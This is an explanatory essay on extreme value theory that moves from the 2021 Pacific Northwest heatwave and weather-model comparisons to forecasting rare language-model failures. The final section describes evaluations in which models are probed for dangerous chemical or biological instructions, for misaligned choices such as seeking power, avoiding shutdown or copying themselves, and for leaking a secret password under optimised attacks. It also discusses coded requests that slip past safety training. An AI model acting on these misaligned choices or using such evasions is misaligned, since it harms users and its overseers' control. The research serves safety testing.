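In Zhang and colleagues' model, most stations had a 5% to 30% chance of reaching their 2021 temperature in that summer's conditions. Philip and colleagues estimated a chance of about 0.1% for the regional average. The two figures measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues include places in Nevada and California where 2021 was fairly ordinary. Even so, the same heatwave can look impossible, extremely rare or merely unusual depending on the assumptions.

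### A thousand simulated years

In *Typicality of the 2021 Western North America Summer Heatwave*, Lucarini, Galfi and colleagues (2022) replaced the short record with a 1,000-year climate model simulation under pre-industrial conditions. They studied average temperatures over 7 and 15 days because a heatwave's harm depends largely on how long it lasts.

Their method uses *large deviation theory*, which describes how likely an average is to be far from its usual value. The chance that an average over τ days is at least *a* degrees above its usual value is roughly e^(−τI(*a*)), where I(*a*) is the rate function. For temperatures, I(*a*) is nearly proportional to *a*², so doubling the excess multiplies the exponent by about four. If one excess has a 1 in 100 chance, an excess twice as large has a chance of about 1 in 100 million.

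The theory also implies that when an event is extreme enough, most of the ways it can happen look alike. Lucarini and colleagues found this in the simulation, where the worst heatwaves in the core of the affected region shared a powerful ridge of high pressure. The weather maps of June 2021 closely resembled those of the simulated heatwaves. The model could therefore produce this kind of heatwave without any information about the 2021 event.

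Near Vancouver, a 7-day excess as large as the one in 2021 had a return period of 333 years, or 53 years after Lucarini and colleagues allowed for 1.2 °C of warming. At a point farther inland, the return period before the warming adjustment was 500 years, which is what two events in the 1,000-year simulation would give. Two events are compatible with a true return period from about 140 to 4,000 years. At another point in western Canada, the simulation contained no 7-day event as extreme as 2021.

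This repair assumes that one climate model represents the atmosphere well enough and that warming raises all temperatures equally without changing how much they vary. Lucarini and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and suggest that the event may be missing because the model cannot reproduce a local process behind it.

### How mild is the assumption?

The extrapolation failed in 2021, but any extrapolation needs some assumption. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, a review by Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), points out that there is no information where there are no data. Flexible models such as neural networks assume very little about the process that generated their data, so they can behave arbitrarily outside the range of those data. Extreme value theory makes what the review calls mild assumptions, chiefly that the tail approaches the generalised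 Pareto form, which holds for a large majority of well-known distributions. Assuming that temperatures follow a normal distribution would be a much stronger assumption, because it fixes the shape of the tail in advance.

Analysts can also test part of the assumption by refitting the curve at several thresholds and checking whether ξ stays the same. If the generalised Pareto formula holds above one threshold, it must also hold above any higher threshold, with the same ξ. Raising the threshold by x changes only the scale, from σ to σ + ξx. In the earlier example, raising it by 3 should reduce the scale from 1 to 0.7 if ξ is −0.1, and increase it to 1.6 if ξ is 0.2. If ξ drifts steadily as the threshold rises, the threshold was probably too low.

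However, Engelke and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off between bias and variance. A low threshold includes ordinary values that don't follow the formula, while a high one leaves too few values to estimate ξ well. The effective sample is always much smaller than the full one. For example, a station with 71 years of readings has about 26,000 daily temperatures but only 71 annual maxima.

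Some analysts compensate for scarce data with a further assumption. *Estimating Causal Attribution of Anthropogenic Forcing on High-Temperature Extremes* (2026) uses a prior that restricts ξ to between −0.5 and 0.5 and favours negative values, because earlier studies of annual maximum temperatures often found them. Before the analysis uses any data, this prior gives a probability of about 94% that an upper limit exists. It makes the estimates more stable, but the earlier studies relied on the kind of short record that misled analysts in 2021.

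A fitted limit is also easy to overinterpret. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of heat and the French grid, interprets such a limit as "the maximal possible temperature". The study reports the uncertainty of its estimates, but so did Philip and colleagues, and the 2021 heat exceeded their best estimate of the limit by more than 4 °C.

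### Changing conditions and new mechanisms

Global warming violates the theorem's requirement of an unchanging distribution. Letting μ rise with global temperature deals with the simplest kind of change, but the shape of the tail may change too. *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) found that ξ became negative in most climate models after 2010 when the simulations included human influence, and showed no significant trend when they did not. A curve whose ξ could change sign fitted significantly better than one with a constant ξ, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Such comparisons can detect a gradual change once it has affected enough of the data.

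No such comparison can detect a separate mechanism that has not yet operated. Suppose that in 1 summer in 200, an unusual combination of weather adds 8 °C to the hottest day. A 71-year record has a 70% chance of containing no such summer. If it contains none, the data look exactly as they would if the mechanism did not exist, so a goodness-of-fit test, a change of threshold or a confidence interval cannot reveal it. Extreme value theory then limits the mechanism's possible frequency no better than counting does. By the 3/n rule, 71 summers without it show with 95% confidence only that it operates less than about once in 24 summers.

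It is still unclear whether the 2021 heatwave belonged to the same statistical population as earlier ones. Philip and colleagues suggest that the region may have been extremely unlucky, or that several processes may have amplified each other and produced a heatwave from a different population. They assumed bad luck in their calculations but did not rule out the other explanation.

Bercos-Hickey and colleagues favour the view that the heatwave came from a separate population of events. A stationary area of high pressure coincided with severe drought and an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air. They consider the combined effect of the high pressure and the atmospheric river very rare, if not unique.

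Other evidence suggests that the heatwave involved nothing fundamentally new. *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?* (McKinnon and Simpson, 2022) reports that a climate model can produce equally extreme events in places with similar temperature statistics, though rarely. It also finds no sign in the observations that the hottest days are warming faster than the average. *Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier heatwaves had similar ingredients, but that several of those ingredients were exceptionally strong in 2021.

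Meteorologists already understood the conditions that produced the heatwave, so it was probably not an unknown unknown for them. But a curve fitted to 71 annual maxima has no variable for high pressure or moist air, so it could not represent what would happen when the two combined at record strength. A physical model can represent a combination that has never occurred, if its equations cover the processes involved. Forecasters predicted the extreme temperatures several days ahead.

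## Physics equations against learned models in forecasting record weather

A physical weather model calculates how air moves and warms, regardless of the local record. Forecasters now also use models that learn from past weather and contain no physics equations. Comparing how well the two forecast record-breaking weather tests whether a structural prior helps when conditions go beyond past experience. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues concluded that physical models still have the advantage. Papers from June and October dispute this.

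### What each kind of model contains

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. In HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the boxes are about 9 km wide and stacked in 137 layers. Starting from an estimate of the current weather, the model repeatedly calculates how pressure, gravity and the Earth's rotation move the air, and how much mass, energy and water pass from each box to its neighbours.

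Physical laws work the same way in familiar and unfamiliar weather. Dry air, for example, warms by about 9.8 °C for each kilometre it sinks, as the pressure around it rises. Air that sinks 2 km warms by nearly 20 °C, whether it starts at 5 °C or 25 °C. If the air starts unusually hot, the same calculation can give a record temperature.

Clouds, turbulence and evaporation from soil involve processes too small for the model's grid boxes to capture. Modellers represent them with approximate formulas, called parameterisations, which they tune to observations. A formula tuned to ordinary soils could be inaccurate in an exceptional drought. The model would still conserve energy, but it might assign too much to evaporating water and too little to heating the air.

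The learned models in the April study were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. They are neural networks trained on about four decades of ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Each learned to predict the weather some hours later from the weather at a given moment, and it repeats this step to forecast further ahead. None of them enforces conservation of mass or energy.

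However, ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with an earlier version of its physics model. Most learned models also start their forecasts from an estimate of current weather that a physics model helped to produce. So although learned models don't have the physics equations built in as a structural prior, their data already reflect those equations.

### A quarter of a million records

Zhang and colleagues counted a heat record whenever the temperature at a grid point exceeded every ERA5 value for that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, so an unusually mild January day could count. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, excluding Antarctica, although a single heatwave can produce many heat records.

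Across all 2020 weather, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature more accurately than the physics-based HRES at most *lead times* (how far ahead a forecast is made). All three learned models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had a smaller typical error than any of them at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

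The learned models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The physics-based HRES had a nearly constant error on cold records and only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the learned forecasts have an implicit soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. The learned models also tended to miss the same events, possibly because they share that data.

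### Averages and single forecasts

Part of the explanation may be how these models learn. Suppose that, given today's weather, Friday has an 80% chance of reaching 36 °C and a 20% chance of reaching 41 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 37 °C, so a model trained to minimise squared error won't forecast a record, even if it has learned the chances perfectly. A physics model instead simulates one possible future, so it might forecast 41 °C.

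This muting is more obvious when we look only at record days, when the average forecast in the example is always 4 °C too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average can underpredict by a wider margin as analysts select more extreme outcomes. The growing errors in the April study therefore do not prove that learned models have a cap.

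But muting alone doesn't explain why HRES did better. If a physics model's forecast were one of Friday's two futures chosen at random, it would be 5 °C too low on four in five record days and exactly right on the rest. Its average shortfall would also be 4 °C, and its root mean square error would be about 4.5 °C, slightly worse than if it had forecast the average of the two futures. To do better than that average on record days, a single forecast has to be hotter on those days than a random pick would be.

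HRES apparently does. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared HRES with the average of ECMWF's *ensemble*, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. For more than 80% of the heat records in 2022, HRES forecast a higher temperature than the ensemble average. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the average. By the argument above, that is not enough, and HRES must also run too hot in such conditions or contain information that the average lacks.

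HRES also had its largest advantage at short range, where muting should matter least because there are few plausible futures to average.

### Missed records and false alarms

There is evidence that HRES forecasts too many heat extremes. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested HRES on the records of 2022 against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, another learned model. The second author, Zhongwei Zhang, also led the April study. The table converts the paper's rates, combined over forecasts one to ten days ahead, into correct forecasts and false alarms per 1,000 records that occurred.

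| Model | Heat: correct / false | Cold: correct / false | Wind: correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 531 / 990 | 513 / 432 | 377 / 617 |
| GraphCast | 301 / 298 | 303 / 178 | 87 / 187 |
| Pangu-Weather | 184 / 182 | 55 / 42 | 42 / 137 |
| Aurora | 268 / 112 | 353 / 101 | 98 / 55 |

HRES predicted 52% more heat records than occurred, but close to the right number of cold and wind records. A general tendency to predict too many extremes therefore can't explain its advantage on cold and wind.

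Scoring only the days with records ignores false alarms, so a forecaster who predicted a record every day would do very well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the raw heat forecasts in the table, HRES is the best of the four if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. Otherwise Aurora is best.

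Biegert and colleagues also used a score that counts both misses and false alarms, and HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. But this score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, an odd choice for warnings of deadly heat. The April test also builds in a preference between the two mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem of selecting cases by their outcome. In April they also compared how many false alarms each model would give for a given share of records caught, and HRES still gave the fewest. HRES also did better when they selected cases in which both it and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, a selection that doesn't depend on the outcome.

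A forecaster can also correct a muted forecast. If temperatures have often reached 41 °C after a forecast of 37 °C, an experienced forecaster will treat a 37 °C forecast as a warning. In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues used past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to convert each single forecast into a range of probabilities (*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). After this correction, GraphCast did better than HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time they tested.

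This measures how much useful information a forecast contains, even if its raw value is too mild. It is optimistic because the main analysis fitted the correction to the same 2020 data it used for scoring. In a separate check, the researchers fitted the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019 data and applied it to 2020. The two models' ranking stayed largely the same for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but accuracy generally fell more at more extreme thresholds.

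### Learned ensembles

The April study tested models that issue one forecast at a time. In Tandon's (2026) Carbon Brief article, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, called them an "older generation". Newer learned models produce ensembles, or sets of forecasts, so they no longer have to average all possible futures into one. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the ensemble gives a 20% chance of a record.

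Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. They also tested the ensemble with a simple statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The last column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not).

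| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The physics ensemble's average forecast was typically wrong by 2.8 to 4.1 °C when a record occurred, compared with 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the learned ensembles and the corrected physics ensemble.

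Much of the physics ensemble's weakness probably lies outside its conservation laws, since a simple correction removed most of the complete misses. Its 50 forecasts are too similar to one another, and too often all of them are too cool. Its probabilities are also much less reliable at night, when a shallow layer of cold, stable air can form near the ground. Physics models have long represented that layer poorly. However, the correction makes the ensemble forecast too many records.

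Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with a physics ensemble at the previous heat record and at thresholds beyond it. They measured each threshold's distance from the record in year-to-year standard deviations of the month's highest temperature. Their score covers both the chance of passing a threshold and the size of the excess. In two-day forecasts, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble at the record and 55% to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it.

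The larger figure comes mostly from avoiding false alarms, so it is weak evidence against a cap. The physics ensemble forecast heat beyond the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 observations passed that threshold, some of them probably from the same heatwaves, and three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble on those 28. The evidence for cold is better, as all four learned ensembles outperformed the physics ensemble on the 203 observations that broke a cold record by the same standardised margin.

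In forecasting wind, two learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble two days ahead but were nearly 5% worse ten days ahead at the most extreme threshold. A third was worse throughout.

### Two versions of the weather

These comparisons also need a record of the actual weather, and the two standard datasets often disagree. One is ERA5, and the other is HRES's starting maps, which estimate the weather at the moment each forecast begins. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the starting maps, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The starting maps show more detail in mountains and along coasts.

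In its main test, the April study scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against HRES's own starting maps. This is standard practice, intended to avoid penalising a model for differences between the datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead scored every model against the same dataset, using the 2020 forecasts. For heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES when the reference was ERA5 but lost to it when the reference was HRES's starting maps. The forecasts and the selected records were the same in both cases.

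This may help explain why HRES had its largest advantage at short range, where forecast errors are small and so differences between the datasets matter more. It is not a complete explanation, because HRES also beat operational versions of two learned models when Zhang and colleagues scored all three against the starting maps, though those maps may favour HRES.

The April result for wind is more robust. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with every combination of datasets and at every lead time they tested. They did not find the same consistent advantage when they selected cases in other ways, such as records that both models had forecast.

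Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets use their readings. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for heat records by 10% in 3-day forecasts and 19% in 3.5-day forecasts. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. Even so, 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

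The evidence now favours learned ensembles for heat records, at least in 2022. The ensembles also differ in resolution, training data and how they represent uncertainty, so this evidence does not show that the physics equations are unhelpful. NeuralGCM combines atmospheric equations with learned components. In an additional test by Wessel and colleagues, it beat the physics ensemble at most high-temperature thresholds, but the difference was not statistically significant for records. The test did not include an otherwise identical model without the equations, so it cannot isolate what they contribute.

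### Local records and unfamiliar weather

On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London exceeded the city's record in the training data. A day and a half earlier, all 50 physics-based forecasts were too low, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed value. Temperatures around 40 °C were common in the training data for hotter places, so a learned model might forecast a record for London by combining patterns from several regions.

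In another possible example, from Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar weather systems had brought extreme rain elsewhere. But in slides from May 2026, they also cite studies in which learned models did worse than HRES on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Neither case settles how well learned models handle weather unlike anything in their global training data. Wind, moisture and pressure can also combine in unfamiliar ways without breaking any local record.

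A better test is to remove a type of extreme weather from the training data, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast that type. This changes the training data without changing the model's design. Zhang and colleagues cite such work on FourCastNet, another learned model, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included the strongest storms. They suggest adding extremes simulated by physics models to the training data, to provide examples missing from the historical record.

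Both sides accept that learned models often forecast ordinary weather better, and that models trained on squared error tend to underestimate extremes. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to face similar extrapolation problems because those ensembles use the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues found no resulting disadvantage in forecasting record heat, but they say their results "do not rule out" limits on extrapolation. If the atmosphere entered a state unlike any in the historical record, a physics-based model would still apply the same conservation laws, but forecasters would have no comparable past cases for checking its tuned formulas.

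## Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model's worst output, like a record heatwave, may be far rarer than anything in the data collected beforehand. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but users may send it billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extreme value theory in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate how likely rare outputs are at that larger scale.

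### A line through the ten highest scores

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it usually refuses may succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. Like a robot arm's near misses, p is informative even if every answer so far was harmless. The method has five steps:

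1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a particular poison.
2. Measure p for each test query. If the behaviour is a fixed sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. Otherwise, sample many answers and count.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability cannot exceed 1, but this score has no upper limit.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of all queries that score higher than ψ.
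5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line amounts to assuming that the scores have a shape parameter ξ of zero.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and fits the line ln S = −3.32ψ − 16.59. The highest score represents about 1 query in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100, so the fitted part of the line covers a single factor of ten in frequency.

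| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.61 | 10⁻¹⁶ | Fitted |
| 1,000 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | Fitted |
| 10,000 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 | Extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | −0.83 | 0.1 | Extrapolated |

Each test query had at most about a 1-in-100-million chance of producing the behaviour, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to have a 10% chance. If the model answers each of the million queries once, the line implies a just over 40% chance that at least one answer contains the behaviour.

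Three quarters of this line lies beyond the data. Even if the true tail is straight, ten points determine its slope only to within about a third. If the score started from the same point at 1 in 1,000 but rose by a third less for each factor of ten, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would be 1%, and if it rose by a third more, it would be 32%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for dangerous instructions. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological substances. The researchers based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

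They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and asked it multiple-choice questions under each prompt. Each question had one answer option that described a misaligned action, such as seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

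| Forecast | Straight line | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

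The line did better than the normal distribution throughout this table, probably because ordinary queries strongly influence a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The line also underestimated the highest probability of dangerous instructions in only 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. About 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been off by much more than 50. Forecasts for misaligned choices were much closer, partly because some test sets already contained a system prompt that made the misaligned choice likely. When the test sets contained no such prompt, the error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the normal distribution.

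Most of the tests on dangerous instructions used a fixed sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of full answers takes a lot of compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword. They predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and were correct in 75% of cases.

The longest extrapolations covered about three factors of ten. Jones and colleagues think reaching billions of queries needs only "slightly more extrapolation", but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted over one factor of ten across six more. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover attackers who change tactics after seeing how the model responds.

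### A bent tail or a missing kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind these forecasts. The tail must stay nearly linear up to the size of the deployment, and the test queries must include the kinds that will score highest in use.

The forecast can be wrong in either direction if the tail bends. If some safeguard in the example kept every elicitation probability at or below 10⁻⁴, the forecast of 10% would be at least a thousand times too high. A tail heavier than the line makes the forecast too low.

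A kind of query missing from the test also makes the forecast too low. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 hides its request in a code that the model understands but its safety training does not cover. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a million queries will contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores may still lie on a perfect line, but that line describes only uncoded requests.

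Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such errors in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They took prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. They chose that example to illustrate a large error, but it only required extrapolating to fewer than ten times as many prompts.

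These results are worse than those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. One possible reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a substance from the same instruction, which probably made those queries more alike than prompts from thousands of real users.

The fitting procedure also pushes forecasts upwards. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that 1 query in 1,001 exceeds, but the highest score is typically rarer than that on the logarithmic scale used for the fit, so the fitted line tends to rise too quickly. This gives some protection against underestimates when the tail is straight, though Schwarzer and Niekum warn that the margin is unreliable because it depends on the tail's shape.

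### Training the model to fit the forecast

If common queries carry little information about rare ones, a better formula cannot recover what the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore kept the formula and changed the model:

1. They split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
2. They fitted the line to the highest test scores and extended it to the deployment set.
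3. They adjusted the model to reduce the squared difference between the line and the highest deployment scores.
4. They repeated this with new splits, while penalising changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

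In the language-model experiment, the model played a game in which it had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

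In the other main experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps, which appeared in only about 0.15% of the layouts. Training the agent for predictability reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from training it to perform well. With a further correction to the forecast, the factors were 52 and 26, respectively.

On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. Earlier runs on these prompts had penalized changes at the wrong word, which ruined the models' replies.

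A model trained this way might only appear safer. The password score covers just the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger version of the model. Before training, 388 of them contained the password, including 170 that leaked it only after the first word, and after training none contained it.

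The training makes a straight tail more likely, so developers no longer have to hope that the model has one. But they still need a representative set of inputs, now for training as well as testing. The method worked on new passwords and new grids of the kinds used in training, but it was not tested on a kind of attack missing from the training set. A model could therefore have a straight tail on every known kind of query and still fail on coded requests.

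### Can a fitted limit justify unlimited queries?

A straight line in ψ sets no maximum score. A fitted tail with an upper limit may seem to rule out anything worse than that limit, however many queries are made. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about classifiers that predict things such as income or credit risk.

One study changed each person's recorded race, sex or age group and measured how much a classifier's score changed. It fitted an extreme value distribution to the largest changes in each of 80 cases. The shape parameter ξ was negative in 62 of them, which the study interpreted as "enabling extrapolation for an unlimited number of queries".

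However, the scores run from 0 to 1, so we know without a statistical fit that no change can exceed 1. The fitted curve is useful only if it puts the limit in the right place. For Black people in a census dataset, the tail fitted to one neural network's score changes had a location of 0.28, a scale of 0.08 and a ξ of −0.08. These values imply a limit of 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28, which is larger than any possible change.

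The sign of ξ is also uncertain. Each fit used about 50 extreme values, so by the usual formula an estimate of −0.08 has a standard error of about 0.13, and the true value could easily be positive. Yet small differences in ξ had a large effect on the claimed guarantee. One fit with a ξ of −0.03 supported extrapolation to 5,000 queries, while another with −0.06 supported an unlimited number.

At the other extreme, two of the fits had ξ values of −141 and −347. The standard fitting method breaks down when ξ is below −1, because moving the limit closer to the largest value in the data always improves the fit. The estimated worst case then barely exceeds the worst value already observed.

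Even a precisely fitted limit would apply only to the population that supplied the data. The Pacific Northwest heatwave exceeded its fitted limit by more than 4 °C, and a rare kind of applicant could likewise exceed the limit fitted for a classifier. Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true tails, and that the largest change they observe is only a lower bound on the worst case.

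Their method is better suited to comparing classifiers within the range of the data, which doesn't require a guarantee for unlimited queries. It showed, for example, that common techniques for reducing average discrimination increased the estimated worst-case discrimination in 35% of cases.

### Estimates from inside the network

All these forecasts treat the model as a source of scores. Researchers at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to use its internal workings as well. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small language models that always output the *token* (a word or word fragment) with the highest predicted probability. The researchers tried to estimate how often a model would output a particular token when its inputs came from an exactly specified distribution. They established the true frequencies by running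 about 4.3 billion random inputs.

They compared two approaches. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the token, draws them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for this afterwards. If an input has a natural probability of 1 in 100 million but the method draws it half the time, each draw gets a weight of 2 in 100 million. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero if the search finds no input that produces the token.

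The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, uses the numbers the network computes just before it outputs a token. In one version, the researchers split each set of numbers into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder. They then combine every first part with every remainder, so 10,000 recorded inputs give 100 million combinations. Some combinations may produce the token even if none of the recorded inputs did.

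This works if the two parts vary independently. Suppose a token appears only when two internal quantities are both unusually large, and each is large for 1 input in 10,000. If they are independent, the token appears once in 100 million inputs. If the same inputs always make both large, it appears once in 10,000 inputs, and if no input makes both large, it never appears.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers would not have for a real model. They did this partly because their measure of error could not handle an estimate of zero.

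*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining parts avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also tried a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of possible internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each round, eight rounds reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million:

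P = 1/10 × 1/10 × … × 1/10 = 10⁻⁸.

The copies have to resemble states that real inputs would produce, so Parulekar and Liu fitted a distribution to the recorded states. Errors in the tail of that distribution led to some severe underestimates. The method therefore still depended on an assumption about tail shape, now applied to states inside the network.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombining parts was better because its estimates were usually too high.

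The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to simpler networks. Its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network made of successive layers. The algorithm starts with a normal distribution at the input, approximates how each layer changes it, and tracks the most important departures from a normal shape.

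For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. For rare events, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as it takes to run N samples.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training can make more complicated departures from a normal distribution matter, and the algorithm does not track them. ARC hopes to give the algorithm "advice" about which ones matter, updated at each training step, but has not yet shown that this works.

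The broader aim rests on a conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, and at least as well. Jacob Hilton describes this conjecture in his talk *Low probability estimation*. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of that structure might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. So an engineer might not be able to check the explanation by reading it.

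The main assumption in Jones and colleagues' method is that the highest scores continue along a line, while in ARC's approach it is that the calculation includes every internal relationship that matters for the rare output. ARC's approach could be an improvement because if a model contains a mechanism that reacts to coded requests, that mechanism is somewhere in the weights even when no test query activates it. A physical weather model has a similar advantage over a fitted curve. But if the approximation leaves out the relationship that drives the mechanism, the estimate could be badly wrong without any warning in the test results.

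The estimate also depends on the stated distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton could specify theirs exactly, but nobody can do the same for the requests millions of users will make next year.

### Outputs nobody has named

Every method here also needs someone to name the output beforehand. Jones and colleagues chose sentences, keywords and multiple-choice answers; Schwarzer and Niekum chose a password and a list of offensive words; and Wu and Hilton chose single tokens. Perfect forecasts for 19 dangerous substances would give no information about a twentieth that no one had named.

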